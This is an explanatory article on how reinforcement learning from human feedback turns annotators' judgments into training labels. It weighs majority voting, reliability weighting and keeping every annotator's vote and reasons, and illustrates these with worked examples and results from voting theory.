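# Preserving reasons and disagreement in human feedback data for AI alignment

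## How a human judgment becomes a training label

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI models, mainly the language models behind chatbots, on people's judgments of the models' answers. Developers use it when they cannot write down what makes an answer good but people can recognise a good one. For example, no program can check whether a letter of condolence strikes the right tone, so the developer shows people two drafts and asks which is better.

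Annotators are people whom a developer or data company pays or asks to assess model outputs. Their judgments go into a dataset, and most datasets keep a single label per item. Information about who disagreed with that label, and why annotators chose as they did, is usually lost before training starts. Researchers disagree about how much of it is worth keeping.

AI models now do part of the judging. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook last revised in November 2026, reports that AI-made preference data does about as well as human data in academic tests, but that the leading laboratories still guard their human data as a competitive advantage. The laboratories do not publish the mix of human and AI data they use, but Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists preference data among the material for reinforcement learning, and Anthropic's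 system card for the earlier Claude Opus 4.8 has a section on crowd workers.

### From prompt to trained model

The process starts with a prompt (a user's request) and two or more candidate responses from one or several models. An annotator reads the responses and says which is better. A preference pair consists of two responses to the same prompt and the annotator's choice between them.

Developers put some effort into preparing annotators. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes the process for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model that set the pattern for later work. Annotators took a screening test, went through onboarding, and had detailed written instructions for each task and a shared chat room for questions. Annotation projects have since grown. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a public dataset from the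 chip company NVIDIA with over 40,000 pairs, each judged by three to five of more than 6,400 annotators.

Training needs far more judgments than people can supply, so the developer builds a stand-in for them. A reward model is a language model with a small extra component that turns a prompt and a response into one number, the reward. The usual way to fit it rests on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that links the scores of two items to the chance that a judge prefers one of them:

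P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

r_A and r_B are the rewards for responses A and B. If r_A is 2 and r_B is 1, the difference is 1. Since exp(−1) is about 0.37 and 1/1.37 is about 0.73, the formula predicts that an annotator picks A 73% of the time. Equal rewards give 50%. Only the difference matters, so rewards of 102 and 101 also give 73%.

Fitting the reward model means adjusting its parameters until the formula gives high probability to the choices the annotators made. The penalty for each pair is the negative logarithm of that probability. With the scores above, the penalty is 0.31 if the annotator chose A and 1.31 if the annotator chose B, so a wrong guess changes the parameters more than a right one.

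In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the language model being trained (the "policy") writes responses to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm updates the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely. A second term in the objective penalises drift from the starting model, because the reward only approximates what people want and optimising it too far produces high-scoring responses that read badly.

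Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the policy directly on the preference pairs. It raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, using the starting model as the baseline. DPO uses the same pairs and Bradley-Terry formula as reward-model training, so it also cannot recover information missing from the dataset.

### One pair, five votes

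In an invented example, a user writes that their lower back has hurt since they moved some furniture two weeks ago, and asks whether to see a doctor. Response A is cautious. It expresses sympathy, advises an appointment this week and lists warning signs such as numbness in a leg. Response B is direct. It says that most such pain eases within weeks, and advises the user to keep moving, take an ordinary painkiller if needed, and see a doctor if the pain gets worse. Five annotators must say which response is more helpful.

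- Annotator 1 picks A, because a chatbot cannot examine anyone.
- Annotator 2 picks A, because the warning signs are useful information.
- Annotator 3 picks A, because it sounds kinder.
- Annotator 4 picks B, because it says what to do tonight.
- Annotator 5 picks B, because a visit costs money and most sore backs heal.

Physicians also disagreed when grading AI answers to health questions for the HealthBench dataset. Its creators, quoted in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026), attribute the disagreement to risk tolerance and communication style, among other causes. Disagreement is common in ordinary preference data too. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found it in about 39% of pairs in a dataset with four annotators per pair.

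A dataset can store the five judgments in several ways.

| Format | Record for this pair | Possible records from five votes |
|---|---|---|
| Aggregated label | A | 2 |
| Soft label | A 0.6, B 0.4 | 6 |
| Annotator-level labels | 1: A, 2: A, 3: A, 4: B, 5: B | 32 |
| Labels with reasons | The same five, each with its sentence | No fixed limit |

The aggregated label is the option that wins a majority vote. If five people each choose between A and B, there are 32 possible vote records but only two possible labels. Sixteen of the records produce the label "A": one in which everyone chose A, five in which one person dissented, and ten in which two did. Someone who has only the label cannot tell a unanimous vote from a 3–2 vote that one person could have reversed.

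A soft label is the share of annotators who chose each option. It shows how close the vote was but not who chose what, so the ten ways five annotators can split 3 to 2 in favour of A all produce the same label. It also doesn't show the size of the panel unless that is stored separately, since 0.6 could come from five people or five hundred.

Annotator-level labels store each judgment with an anonymous annotator identifier. The identifier adds little for a single pair, but across many pairs it lets a researcher check whether annotators 4 and 5 prefer the direct answer for every health question or only for this one.

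The last format adds a rationale, the annotator's written or marked reason. Annotator 3 voted with the majority only because of tone. If that reason is accurate, a warmer version of the direct answer might have won 3 to 2, and no one could guess this from the other three formats.

Some datasets keep nearly all of this information. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition on learning from disagreement. The competition's four datasets share a file format that records each item's aggregated label, its soft label, the annotators' identifiers and each annotator's own label. Two also include written explanations. In one item, four annotators rated, on a scale from −5 to 5, whether a question about seeing an alien craft means the same as a question about seeing an alien. Their ratings of −1, −3, 5 and 4 average to 1.25, a weak yes that none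 of them gave.

### Where the information drops out

Some of the loss happens before anyone votes. The annotators in the example had to say which response was more "helpful". *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) points out that one person may take that word to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third actionable. Annotators 2, 3 and 4 differed in this way, but the dataset records their votes as answers to the same question. Asking each of them again would not expose the problem, because a person who always reads "helpful" as "informative" will answer consistently.

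The response format also loses information. The scale in HelpSteer3-Preference has six steps, from "response 1 is much better" to "response 2 is much better", with no option for a tie. An annotator can reject a pair as invalid but cannot rate two decent responses as equally good. Someone with no view must also pick a side, and as Ghafouri and colleagues note from survey research, answers shift dramatically when people can say "I don't know". *Hidden Consensus* (2026) measured a related loss by comparing two summaries of the same data, one showing which responses people found acceptable and the other showing which single response won. Of three kinds of response, the weakest was still accepted by a two-thirds majority on 73 prompts, compared with 79 and 80 for the others. Naming one winner per prompt discarded 80% of the weakest kind's acceptances.

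Most datasets also don't record the annotator's reason for a choice. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) explains that the reward model therefore learns which response won but not which qualities made it win, and may learn to favor a surface pattern such as length or politeness. In the back-pain pair, the cautious answer differs from the direct one in its advice, its warning signs and its sympathy, and the label "A" counts in favor of all three at once.

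A majority vote then discards the dissenting labels, whatever the reasons behind them. With a small panel, those reasons are hard to judge afterwards. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026), a study of hate-speech labels with three annotators per post, acknowledges that a 2 to 1 split could come from a real difference in what people consider hate speech or from one person misreading the post.

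Many pipelines also discard some judgments. For each pair, Wang and colleagues keep the three scores that agree most with each other. They exclude the pair if those three lie more than two points apart, reasoning that the task was too subjective or that annotators missed something important. Otherwise, they average the three scores and round the result. Suppose the five annotators in the example give −2, −2, −1, +1 and +2, where a minus favours the cautious answer. The rule keeps −2, −2 and −1, whose average rounds to −2, so the stored label is that the cautious answer is "better", one step above "slightly better". The label does not record that two annotators preferred the other answer. The annotators also wrote justifications of 10 to 50 words, but the overall score is calculated only from the numbers.

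Even the strength of a preference often goes unused. In early work, Anthropic collected preferences on an eight-point scale but, as Lambert notes, reduced them to a binary signal to train the reward model.

The last loss of information is in the reward itself. If all five votes go into training as separate comparisons, the best fit for this pair alone is a score gap of about 0.41, which the Bradley-Terry formula converts back to 60%. If only the verdict goes in, the training penalty keeps shrinking as the gap widens and the predicted probability approaches certainty, so only the other pairs in the dataset limit the gap. Even when the reward preserves the 60%, it reduces the votes to a single number. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), a survey that applies the mathematics of voting to AI training, observes that one comparison per person cannot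 distinguish an indifferent population from one split evenly between strong and opposite preferences, because both produce 50%.

Training the policy can then magnify a small reward gap. In the idealised solution that Halpern and colleagues give, the policy's odds between two responses equal the starting model's odds multiplied by exp(β × reward gap), where β sets how strongly training favours high rewards. If the starting model writes both answers equally often and β is 1, a 60/40 split among annotators leads the policy to write the cautious answer 60% of the time. If β is 10, the odds in favour of the cautious answer are 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58 to 1, so users almost never see the answer that 40% of annotators preferred.

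### Measuring agreement

Dataset builders usually report disagreement as a summary statistic. The simplest is raw agreement, the share of cases in which two annotators gave the same label. In the example, the five annotators form ten pairs. Three pairs agree on A and one agrees on B, so raw agreement is 4 in 10.

Raw agreement should be compared with chance, because people who answer at random also agree some of the time. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) explains that with two options, a random annotator would match another half the time. The annotators in that early OpenAI experiment agreed 72% of the time, only 22 percentage points above chance.

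Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It takes the agreement above chance and divides it by the most there could have been: (observed − chance) / (1 − chance). A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than luck. If chance is 50%, then 72% raw agreement gives 0.22/0.50, or 0.44. Chance is higher when one label dominates. Borgohain and Mariathas had three AI models sort grading criteria into three types and found 80% raw agreement, but most criteria fell into one type, so chance alone would have produced 65%. That gives 0.15/0.35, or 0.43, slightly worse than the 72%. (They used Fleiss' kappa, a version for more than two raters.)

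Kappa depends on which annotations a dataset's builders keep. For HelpSteer3-Preference, Wang and colleagues report a weighted kappa of 0.89, which penalizes large disagreements more than small ones. They attribute this score partly to first removing outlying scores and disputed pairs. A high kappa after such filtering is weak evidence that the original annotators agreed.

### Three positions on what to keep

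One position is that a dataset should hold one agreed label for each item, because annotators who follow clear instructions are mostly estimating the same thing and their disagreements are mostly error. A second is that it should hold every annotator's judgment, because much disagreement reflects legitimate differences between people, which Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025) call "human label variation" in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*. A third is that it should also hold the annotators' reasons, much as a court that rules by majority still publishes dissenting opinions.

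Their disagreement is partly about facts. If annotators 4 and 5 misread the question, or had no view and clicked something anyway, storing their votes preserves noise. If they weigh the cost of a doctor's visit differently from the other three, the majority vote has erased a real difference. The case for storing reasons also depends on whether annotator 3's sentence about kindness describes what led to that annotator's choice, and people do not always explain their own choices accurately.

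It is also an open question whether a model trained or tested on the fuller record does any better, and on what measure. A developer must still turn five votes and five sentences into a training target, which means choosing whose judgment counts when annotators disagree. Each extra annotator or written sentence adds expense and takes time, and identifiers that link one person's judgments across thousands of items create a privacy risk.

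## The case for one agreed label

Many questions that annotators face have a right answer. Whether a response gives the wrong date for a battle, or ignores a request to reply in French, does not depend on who is reading it. Annotators still get such questions wrong because they are tired, rushed or uninformed. A dissenting vote on such a question is usually a mistake, so a dataset that preserves every vote includes these mistakes.

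### How a majority cancels errors

Suppose five annotators each judge correctly 70% of the time, and their errors are independent, meaning that one annotator's mistake makes another's no more likely. The majority is right whenever at least three of them are:

P(majority right) = 10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ = 0.309 + 0.360 + 0.168 ≈ 0.84

The terms are the probabilities that exactly three, exactly four and all five annotators are right. The 10 and the 5 count the ways to choose which three or four annotators are right. Under the same assumptions, the majority would be right 78% of the time with three annotators and 92% with eleven. A developer who trains on every vote separately therefore has five times as many labels, but 30% of them are wrong, compared with 16% of majority labels.

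The Marquis de Condorcet published the general result in 1785. If voters err independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong, a majority becomes more reliable as the group grows, and its chance of being right approaches certainty (*Jury Theorems*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2021). If each voter is more likely to be wrong, adding voters makes the majority less reliable, so five independent annotators who are each right 40% of the time produce a correct majority only 32% of the time.

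### Weighting annotators by reliability

A majority vote counts careless and careful annotators equally. Suppose options A and B are equally likely beforehand. An annotator with 90% accuracy chooses A, and two annotators with 60% accuracy choose B. If A is true, the chance of seeing these three votes is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144. If B is true, it is 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036. A is therefore four times as likely as B, with a probability of 0.8, even though the majority chose B. B would become more likely than A only if at least six of the weaker annotators all chose it.

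In practice the developer rarely knows who is accurate, because checking that requires the right answers, and those are what the annotators are there to supply. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, found a way round this for medical records, where several doctors had taken the same patient's history and nobody knew the true facts. Their method estimates the true labels and the annotators' error rates together:

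1. Guess the true labels, for example by majority vote.
2. Compare each annotator's votes with the guesses to estimate that annotator's error rates.
3. Use the error rates to recalculate how probable each label is for each item, as in the example above.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

The method estimates a separate error rate for each true label, so even biased annotators are useful. Someone who calls almost everything harmful provides little information with that label but a lot with "harmless". Passonneau and Carpenter (2014), in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, also show that an annotator's votes cancel out of the calculation if they don't depend on the item. They applied the method to crowd workers' judgments of which sense a word had in a sentence, with up to 25 workers per item. The method produced a probability for every label, and collecting the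 data cost less than half as much as the conventional approach with trained annotators.

*Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) compares Dawid-Skene with majority voting in a simulation with three to seven votes per item. Dawid-Skene recovered the true label six to seven percentage points more often. The lead shrank to 3.0 to 3.5 points when no simulated annotators deliberately answered wrongly. The test was favourable to Dawid-Skene because every item had a true label by construction and the annotators erred independently.

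Preference data offers no such guarantee, but *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) applies a version of Dawid-Skene to it anyway. The researchers assume that each pair has a hidden true preference, which can be a tie. In MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 pairs judged by 227 annotators, they estimated the annotators' average reliability at about 0.65. Their method classed 29% of pairs as ties, compared with 12% under equal voting, and they dropped the ties from training. They also gave contested pairs less weight. With their scaling constant set to 1, a 3–2 split between equally reliable annotators gets a weight of 0.51, and a unanimous vote gets 0.88.

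The changes raised the score of a small Llama 3 model trained with DPO from 43.7% to 46.6% on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests. Scores improved in most of the other comparisons but fell slightly in a few.

This method is the best available way to correct majority verdicts, but it requires each annotator's labels, so it can't be used on a dataset that stores only the verdicts. Huang and colleagues' second dataset, HelpSteer2, had no annotator identifiers, so they used each judgment's position in the list as a stand-in.

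### One written rule for everyone

Even when a question has no right answer, a developer can decide on one. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two ways of running an annotation project. In descriptive annotation, annotators give their own views, and the dataset works like a detailed survey. In prescriptive annotation, they all apply one belief that the dataset's creators have written into the guidelines. If two annotators then disagree, either someone has misapplied the guidelines or the guidelines are unclear, and the creators can correct either problem.

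Röttger and colleagues tested the difference on 200 Twitter posts, which three groups of 20 annotators labelled as hateful or not.

| Instructions | Raw agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 74% | 0.20 |
| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?", with detailed guidelines | 94% | 0.78 |
| The same question about criteria, with only a short definition | 73% | 0.15 |

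Detailed guidelines produced the agreement, while merely telling people to apply criteria had no measurable effect. But a kappa of 0.78 shows only that annotators applied the same rule, and they could agree just as closely when applying a bad one.

In the back-pain example, suppose the developer's rule is that for common minor complaints the model should give self-care advice first and then say when to see a doctor. The direct answer follows this rule better, so all five annotators should choose it, including the three who personally prefer the cautious one. The agreed label can therefore differ from what most annotators would want.

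In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) uses "extension" for the role in which annotators extend the designers' own judgment to cases the designers have no time to consider. He cites InstructGPT's developers, who wrote that "we are aligning to our preferences" and used 75% agreement with their own labels as a soft cut-off when hiring annotators. Coyne argues that a single binary label is usually enough when annotators have this role, because disagreement is just noise around the designers' view.

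Developers now publish much longer statements of what they want. *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, 2026) reports that frontier developers around the world have begun to release documents describing how their models should behave. Anthropic says its constitution is a crucial part of training and directly shapes Claude's behaviour (*Claude's new constitution*, 2026). OpenAI revises its Model Spec partly in response to public feedback, and runs tests to measure how closely its models follow it.

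OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) argues for a single standard even though the company accepts that models often work where no one moral answer would satisfy everybody. It argues that people need a public target so that they can tell whether a surprising answer is a fault or a policy, and object to the policy if they dislike it. Much of the Spec consists of defaults that users and developers can override. A user can ask for blunter medical advice, for example, so training toward one default does not force the same answer on everyone.

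### Removing avoidable disagreement

Better preparation can prevent some disagreement between annotators. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (Kraus and Kroll, 2025) recommends clear instructions, practice rounds in which annotators can ask questions, and short tasks, because tired people make more mistakes. It also recommends running a small pilot and examining each disagreement. If clearer wording would have prevented a disagreement, the designer should fix the wording before the main study.

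Kraus and Kroll do not expect this to remove all disagreement. They want to keep it on questions such as whether a remark is sexist, where people's judgments draw on their experience and beliefs. Counting how often a name appears in a document has one correct result, so a different count is an error. Much disagreement remained in their own case study, in which 80 participants judged whether various questions called for a subjective or value-based answer. The participants had been given a worked example and a practice question, and had passed an attention check that excluded six others, but their agreement was only 0.21 on a chance-corrected scale similar to kappa.

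Pushing for more agreement can also make the labels worse. Kraus and Kroll recount how researchers at UCLA sorted television programmes by level of violence and worked hard to get their annotators to agree. The annotators did agree, but the scheme put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*, which few viewers would have done.

### A model has to answer

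The person with the sore back gets one reply. Even a reply that gives both the cautious and the direct advice has to put one first and convey some level of alarm. If a dataset keeps all five votes, someone must later decide how to combine them to produce that reply, and may do so without noticing, by accepting a default setting in the training code. Defenders of a single label can reasonably say that the people responsible for the model should make this decision deliberately and write it down.

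Majority voting can also be defended on grounds other than accuracy. It is the usual way to settle a dispute, and Coyne notes that many people think it gives the losers a reason to accept the result, particularly when they can expect to win on other issues. This defence is weaker if the same people always lose, as annotators 4 and 5 would if they preferred direct advice on every health question.

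The need to decide also doesn't determine when a developer should decide. Coyne quotes Gordon and colleagues, who observed in 2022 that no classifier can please every user and concluded that "we have to make a choice". Their system, jury learning, models every annotator separately and lets the developer choose afterwards whose views should count. A developer who deletes the votes when building the dataset also chooses whose views count, but can't change that choice later.

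### Where the assumptions fail

When used to remove error, majority voting and Dawid-Skene both assume that each item has one true label. If three annotators always prefer cautious health advice and two always prefer direct advice, Dawid-Skene, starting from the majority vote, will label the cautious response correct every time and estimate that the two dissenters are always wrong. It will then count a dissenter's vote for the direct response as evidence for the cautious one. In Huang and colleagues' scheme, the dissenters would also get low reliability scores, and a pair with a 3–2 vote would get a weight closer to that of a unanimous pair. Real annotators are less consistent than this, which weakens the effect but doesn't change its direction. Huang and colleagues say that their hidden preference is a statistical summary and isn't meant to impose one objectively correct answer, but the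 calculation doesn't distinguish a consistent difference in taste from incompetence.

Independence often fails even when there is a true label. *Jury Theorems* points out that voters who never communicate can still make the same mistakes, because they share evidence, concepts and working conditions. Suppose that in 20% of pairs the worse response is longer and looks more thorough, so each annotator is right only 30% of the time on those pairs and 80% on the rest. Average accuracy is still 70%, but a majority of five is right about 79% of the time, instead of the 84% expected if their errors were independent. Even a majority of a thousand would be right only about 80% of the time, because most annotators would choose the wrong answer on the misleading pairs. High agreement would not reveal the problem. Passonneau and Carpenter describe a project in which annotators tended to miss the same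 hard-to-spot names, and so agreed with each other while being wrong.

Prescriptive annotation does not need a natural truth, but it does need everyone to read the rule the same way. Röttger and colleagues concede that no guidelines cover every case, and that annotators fill the gaps with personal judgment. Behaviour specifications have gaps as well. OpenAI says one of its regular reasons for revising the Model Spec is that reasonable people read some passages differently. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduces the October 2026 version, which puts more weight on good judgment in situations that instructions do not address. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz objects that many of the new examples have obvious answers and do not show what to do in difficult cases. Annotators most need a shared rule in those cases.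 Without one, they will probably disagree about as much as people reporting their personal feelings, as the group with the short definition of hate speech did.

Coyne thinks vague instructions may partly explain the low agreement common in this field. If annotators are told only to check that outputs are "helpful, truthful, and harmless", one may apply company policy, another community standards and a third a personal view. He also warns that a developer could present such labels as its annotators' independent judgment, even though its own instructions and hiring tests did much to shape them. The developer would then appear to share responsibility that it still holds.

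## The case for keeping every annotator's judgment

In the back-pain example, a single label discards the votes of annotators 4 and 5. Researchers give two arguments for keeping such votes. The moral argument is that people differ in what they value, and a system built to serve them should not ignore any of them. The technical argument is that pooling the votes of people who differ can produce the wrong answer even for a developer who cares only about the average user. One can accept either argument and reject the other.

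### From noise to an end in itself

For decades, builders of language datasets treated disagreement among annotators as noise around one correct answer. Aroyo and Welty argued against this in *Truth Is a Lie* (2015), an article on what they called the seven "myths" of human annotation. In 2022, Plank coined the term "human label variation" for legitimate disagreement.

At that stage, researchers kept disagreement mostly because training on it might make a model more robust. That reason would no longer hold if an experiment found no gain. Xu and colleagues, including Plank, argue that datasets should preserve variation whether or not it improves a model, because it embodies the plurality of human values. They call it a *Selbstzweck*, German for an end in itself. Part of their argument is that the use of language systems has changed. Early systems parsed sentences or retrieved documents for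 organisations, experts defined the right output, and ordinary people had no part in the design. Chat models now advise the public and can influence users' political beliefs, so a model that habitually favours the majority view could affect a whole society.

Keeping every annotator's judgment doesn't ensure that it affects training, since a developer could store the dissenters' labels and still train every model on the majority's choice. It also protects only the views of people who were hired to annotate. Xu and colleagues accept this, and recommend recruiting annotators as a survey researcher would, with a defined target population and quotas for groups within it. They cite an analysis that found developers of major models had virtually stopped reporting their annotators' backgrounds after 2022. The case for keeping every judgment is also weak when annotators apply a developer's written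 rule, because their votes then don't express their own values.

The technical argument needs no view about pluralism at all. It starts from arithmetic.

### When the vote and the average disagree

*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) gives an example in which nine people in ten think the second of two responses is slightly better, while the tenth finds it offensive.

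| | Value of first response | Value of second response |
|---|---|---|
| 90% of people | 0.5 | 1 |
| 10% of people | 0.5 | −10 |
| Average | 0.5 | −0.1 |

The second response's average is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−10) = −0.1, so the first response serves people better on average. Now suppose everyone compares the two responses, and each person's choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula with that person's own values.

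1. For someone in the majority, the second response is ahead by 0.5. The chance of choosing it is 1 / (1 + exp(−0.5)), or 0.62.
2. For someone in the minority, it is behind by 10.5. The chance of choosing it is about 0.00003.
3. Across the population, the second response wins 0.9 × 0.62 + 0.1 × 0.00003, or 56% of comparisons.
4. Shirali and colleagues report the result as a score against an opponent picked at random from the two responses. Half the time a response meets itself, which counts as a tie. The second response therefore scores 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.56 = 0.53, and the first scores 0.47.

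A reward model that fits these votes puts the second response 0.24 ahead, when its true average is 0.6 behind.

The error arises because a probability cannot fall below zero. Once the minority almost never picks the second response, disliking it more has no further effect on the vote. If the minority valued it at −100, it would do more harm than good but still win 56% of comparisons. If they disliked it only mildly, valuing it at −1, it would be the right choice, with an average value of 0.8, yet its share of the vote would rise only to 58%.

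The same 56% would also come from a population in which everyone values the second response 0.24 more than the first, and in that population the vote is correct. More anonymous votes on this pair can't show which population produced them. Shirali and colleagues prove that, in general, no method can reliably learn from anonymous comparisons which response has the higher average value.

The example does depend on adding up values across people. In the Bradley-Terry model, the size of the gap between two values describes how consistently someone chooses, and a person can choose consistently without feeling strongly. A critic can therefore deny that the minority's −10 and the majority's 1 are on the same scale. Shirali and colleagues defend the average partly on mathematical grounds. Adding 5 to all of one person's values changes none of that person's choices, so a sensible rule should give the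 same ranking before and after. Only weighted sums of people's values pass this test. Maximising the value for the worst-off person fails it, because comparisons never establish who is worst off. The researchers acknowledge that the weights remain a social and political choice. A policymaker might want to give disadvantaged people more weight.

### Hidden context and the Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) introduced the term "hidden context" for whatever affects people's judgments but is missing from the data, such as which type of person made each judgment. They showed that preference learning under hidden context follows an old voting rule. Halpern and colleagues trace the mathematics behind this result to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 work on tournament scores.

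The rule is the Borda count, named after an 18th-century French mathematician. In an election with ranked ballots, a candidate earns one point from each voter for every rival whom that voter ranks lower. For model responses, the equivalent score is the chance that a randomly chosen annotator prefers the response to a randomly drawn alternative:

Borda(y) = average, over alternatives y′, of P(y preferred to y′)

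A reward model trained on pooled comparisons ranks responses exactly by Borda score, which is a response's average win rate, under three conditions: it has unlimited data, it can give each response any score, and the dataset's builder draws both members of each pair independently from the same pool. At the best fit, each response's predicted average win rate must equal its actual one, because otherwise raising or lowering its score would reduce the training penalty. A higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, so the model's scores rank the responses by their actual win rates.

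Pooling judgments does no harm when everyone shares the same values, because the Borda order then matches the order of those values. When people differ, the Borda order ranks widely accepted options above strongly supported ones. Shirali and colleagues illustrate this with summaries of three lengths and three equally common types of reader.

| Reader | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type A | 0 | 1 | 4 |
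| Type B | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Type C | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

The medium summary has the lowest average, but pooled training ranks it first because it wins 50.3% of comparisons against each of the long and short summaries. Types B and C each choose it over the long summary 73% of the time, which just outweighs type A's strong preference for the long one. Only type C likes the medium summary best, and only mildly.

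The Borda count also depends on which alternatives happen to be in the dataset. In another of their examples, half the population values two responses at 6 and 1, and the other half values them at 3 and 9. The second response has the higher average, 5 against 4.5, and narrowly wins the vote. Adding a third response that everyone values at 2 reverses the ranking, though nobody's opinion of the first two has changed. The first response now scores 0.62 and the second 0.55, because the first beats the third more reliably than the second does.

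To see how often this could happen with real opinions, Shirali and colleagues estimated values for the answer options in 1,519 Pew Research Center survey questions. Changing how often each option appears in comparisons could reorder the options in 306 questions and change which option ranked first in 136. The respondents never made pairwise comparisons, so the results show how sensitive the rule is on realistic opinions but don't measure an effect in a trained model.

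### Why a third option helps

Some disagreements can't be detected in pooled comparisons. In *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025) consider a population in which each person makes one choice and nobody records who made it. Suppose half the people like direct answers and the other half dislike them equally strongly. If someone in the first half picks the more direct of two answers with probability p, someone in the second half picks it with probability 1 − p. The average is 50% for every pair, whatever p is, so the population looks indifferent no matter how many such choices a developer collects.

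Asking annotators to choose among three answers can reveal the split. For the back-pain question, the three could be a cautious answer, a direct one, and one halfway between. With suitably strong preferences, the half of annotators who like directness pick the direct answer 95% of the time, the halfway answer 5% of the time, and the cautious one almost never. The other half favors the cautious answer just as strongly. The halfway answer then wins about 5% of choices in this divided population and a third of them in an indifferent one, even though every two-way vote is 50–50 in both. Picking the best of three helps because each choice records two comparisons by the same person. Someone who picks the direct answer has ranked it above both the halfway answer and the cautious one.

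The general theorem, which Chidambaram and colleagues take from econometrics, says that unlimited choices among three or more options determine the full distribution of preferences. It assumes that:

- each person's reward is a weighted sum of known features of the response, such as relevance or style
- choices follow the several-option version of the Bradley-Terry formula
- the responses on offer vary enough in all their features
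- people's weights are unrelated to which prompts and responses they see
- extreme weights are rare enough.

The first assumption is the hardest to meet, because real reward models learn their own features. Chidambaram and colleagues leave other kinds of reward model as an open question.

They also tested the idea on simulated users with three personalities, two of them exact opposites. Each user made one choice. Their method sorts users into types while training a model for each type. With three options to choose from, it predicted the preferences of both opposed types with 58% accuracy, compared with 52% and 55% with two options. For the third type, accuracy was slightly lower with three options, at 63% compared with 65%. Models trained with each user's true type, and with more data, reached 76%, 77% and 71%. The extra data accounts for some of that lead, but adding a third option clearly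 recovered only a small part of the accuracy lost by not knowing users' types.

The paper's subtitle, *The Necessity of Ternary Preferences*, overstates its result. Two-way choices are inadequate when each unidentified person supplies just one. If the dataset links many varied two-way choices to the same annotator, a researcher can work out that annotator's weights, so an annotator identifier can replace a third option. However, each annotator must make at least as many choices as the reward model has adjustable weights.

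### How much utility pooling can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, ask how bad the result can get for the average user. They use a measure from voting theory:

distortion = best achievable average utility / average utility that the method achieves

A method's distortion is this ratio for the population on which the method does worst. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 4 means that users could get a quarter of the utility they might have had. Each person's utilities lie between 0 and 1, and a parameter η sets how closely people's choices follow their utilities. At η = 5, someone who values one response at 1 and another at 0 picks the better one 99.3% of the time.

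Some loss is unavoidable if each person supplies one comparison. Take η = 5, and suppose about 20% of people value one special response at 1 and all others at 0, while the remaining 80% value the special response at 0 and all others at 0.1. Votes on every pair then split 50–50, because the minority almost always chooses the special response when it appears, while the majority only slightly favors the alternatives. The special response has an average utility of 0.20, compared with 0.08 for the others, but the votes don't distinguish it. With many responses to choose from, any method will probably miss it and achieve only 40% of the possible utility.

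Gölz and colleagues compare ordinary training with Nash learning from human feedback, a method that borrows from voting theory and trains a model to hold its own against any rival model in head-to-head votes. Their bounds for large η are:

| Method | Free to move any distance from the starting model | Must stay close to the starting model |
|---|---|---|
| Any method, one comparison per person | At least about η/2 | At least about η/2 |
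| RLHF and DPO | At least about η, at most on the order of η² | Can grow exponentially with η |
| Nash learning | About η/2 | About η/2 |

The exponential entry is the alarming one, because real training does keep the model close to its starting point. The construction behind it has three responses, a, b and c. Almost all the comparisons include c, but the starting model hardly ever produces it. The scores of a and b therefore come almost entirely from comparisons with c. Most people prefer c to both and get a little value from a and none from b, while a tiny minority loves b. With the right group sizes, b beats c slightly more often than a does, so it gets a higher score. Training can't move the model far enough to produce c, so the model ends up producing b rather than a, even though b is almost worthless to the average person.

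Haghtalab then re-examined the result with a different team. Their paper, *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited: RLHF Is a Decent Utilitarian Aligner* (Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, 2026), traces the exponential loss to a mismatch between the responses that people compare and the responses that the starting model writes. They study RLHF with a cap on rewards and find that distortion grows only in proportion to η, the best possible rate, when the two sets of responses follow the same distribution. When the distributions differ, distortion grows roughly as η × B in a representative case, where B is a limit on the logarithm of the ratio between a response's frequencies in the two sets. If no response is more than 100 times as common in one set as in the other, B is about 4.6. The paper's plain-language summary describes the loss as relatively moderate unless the mismatch is extreme.

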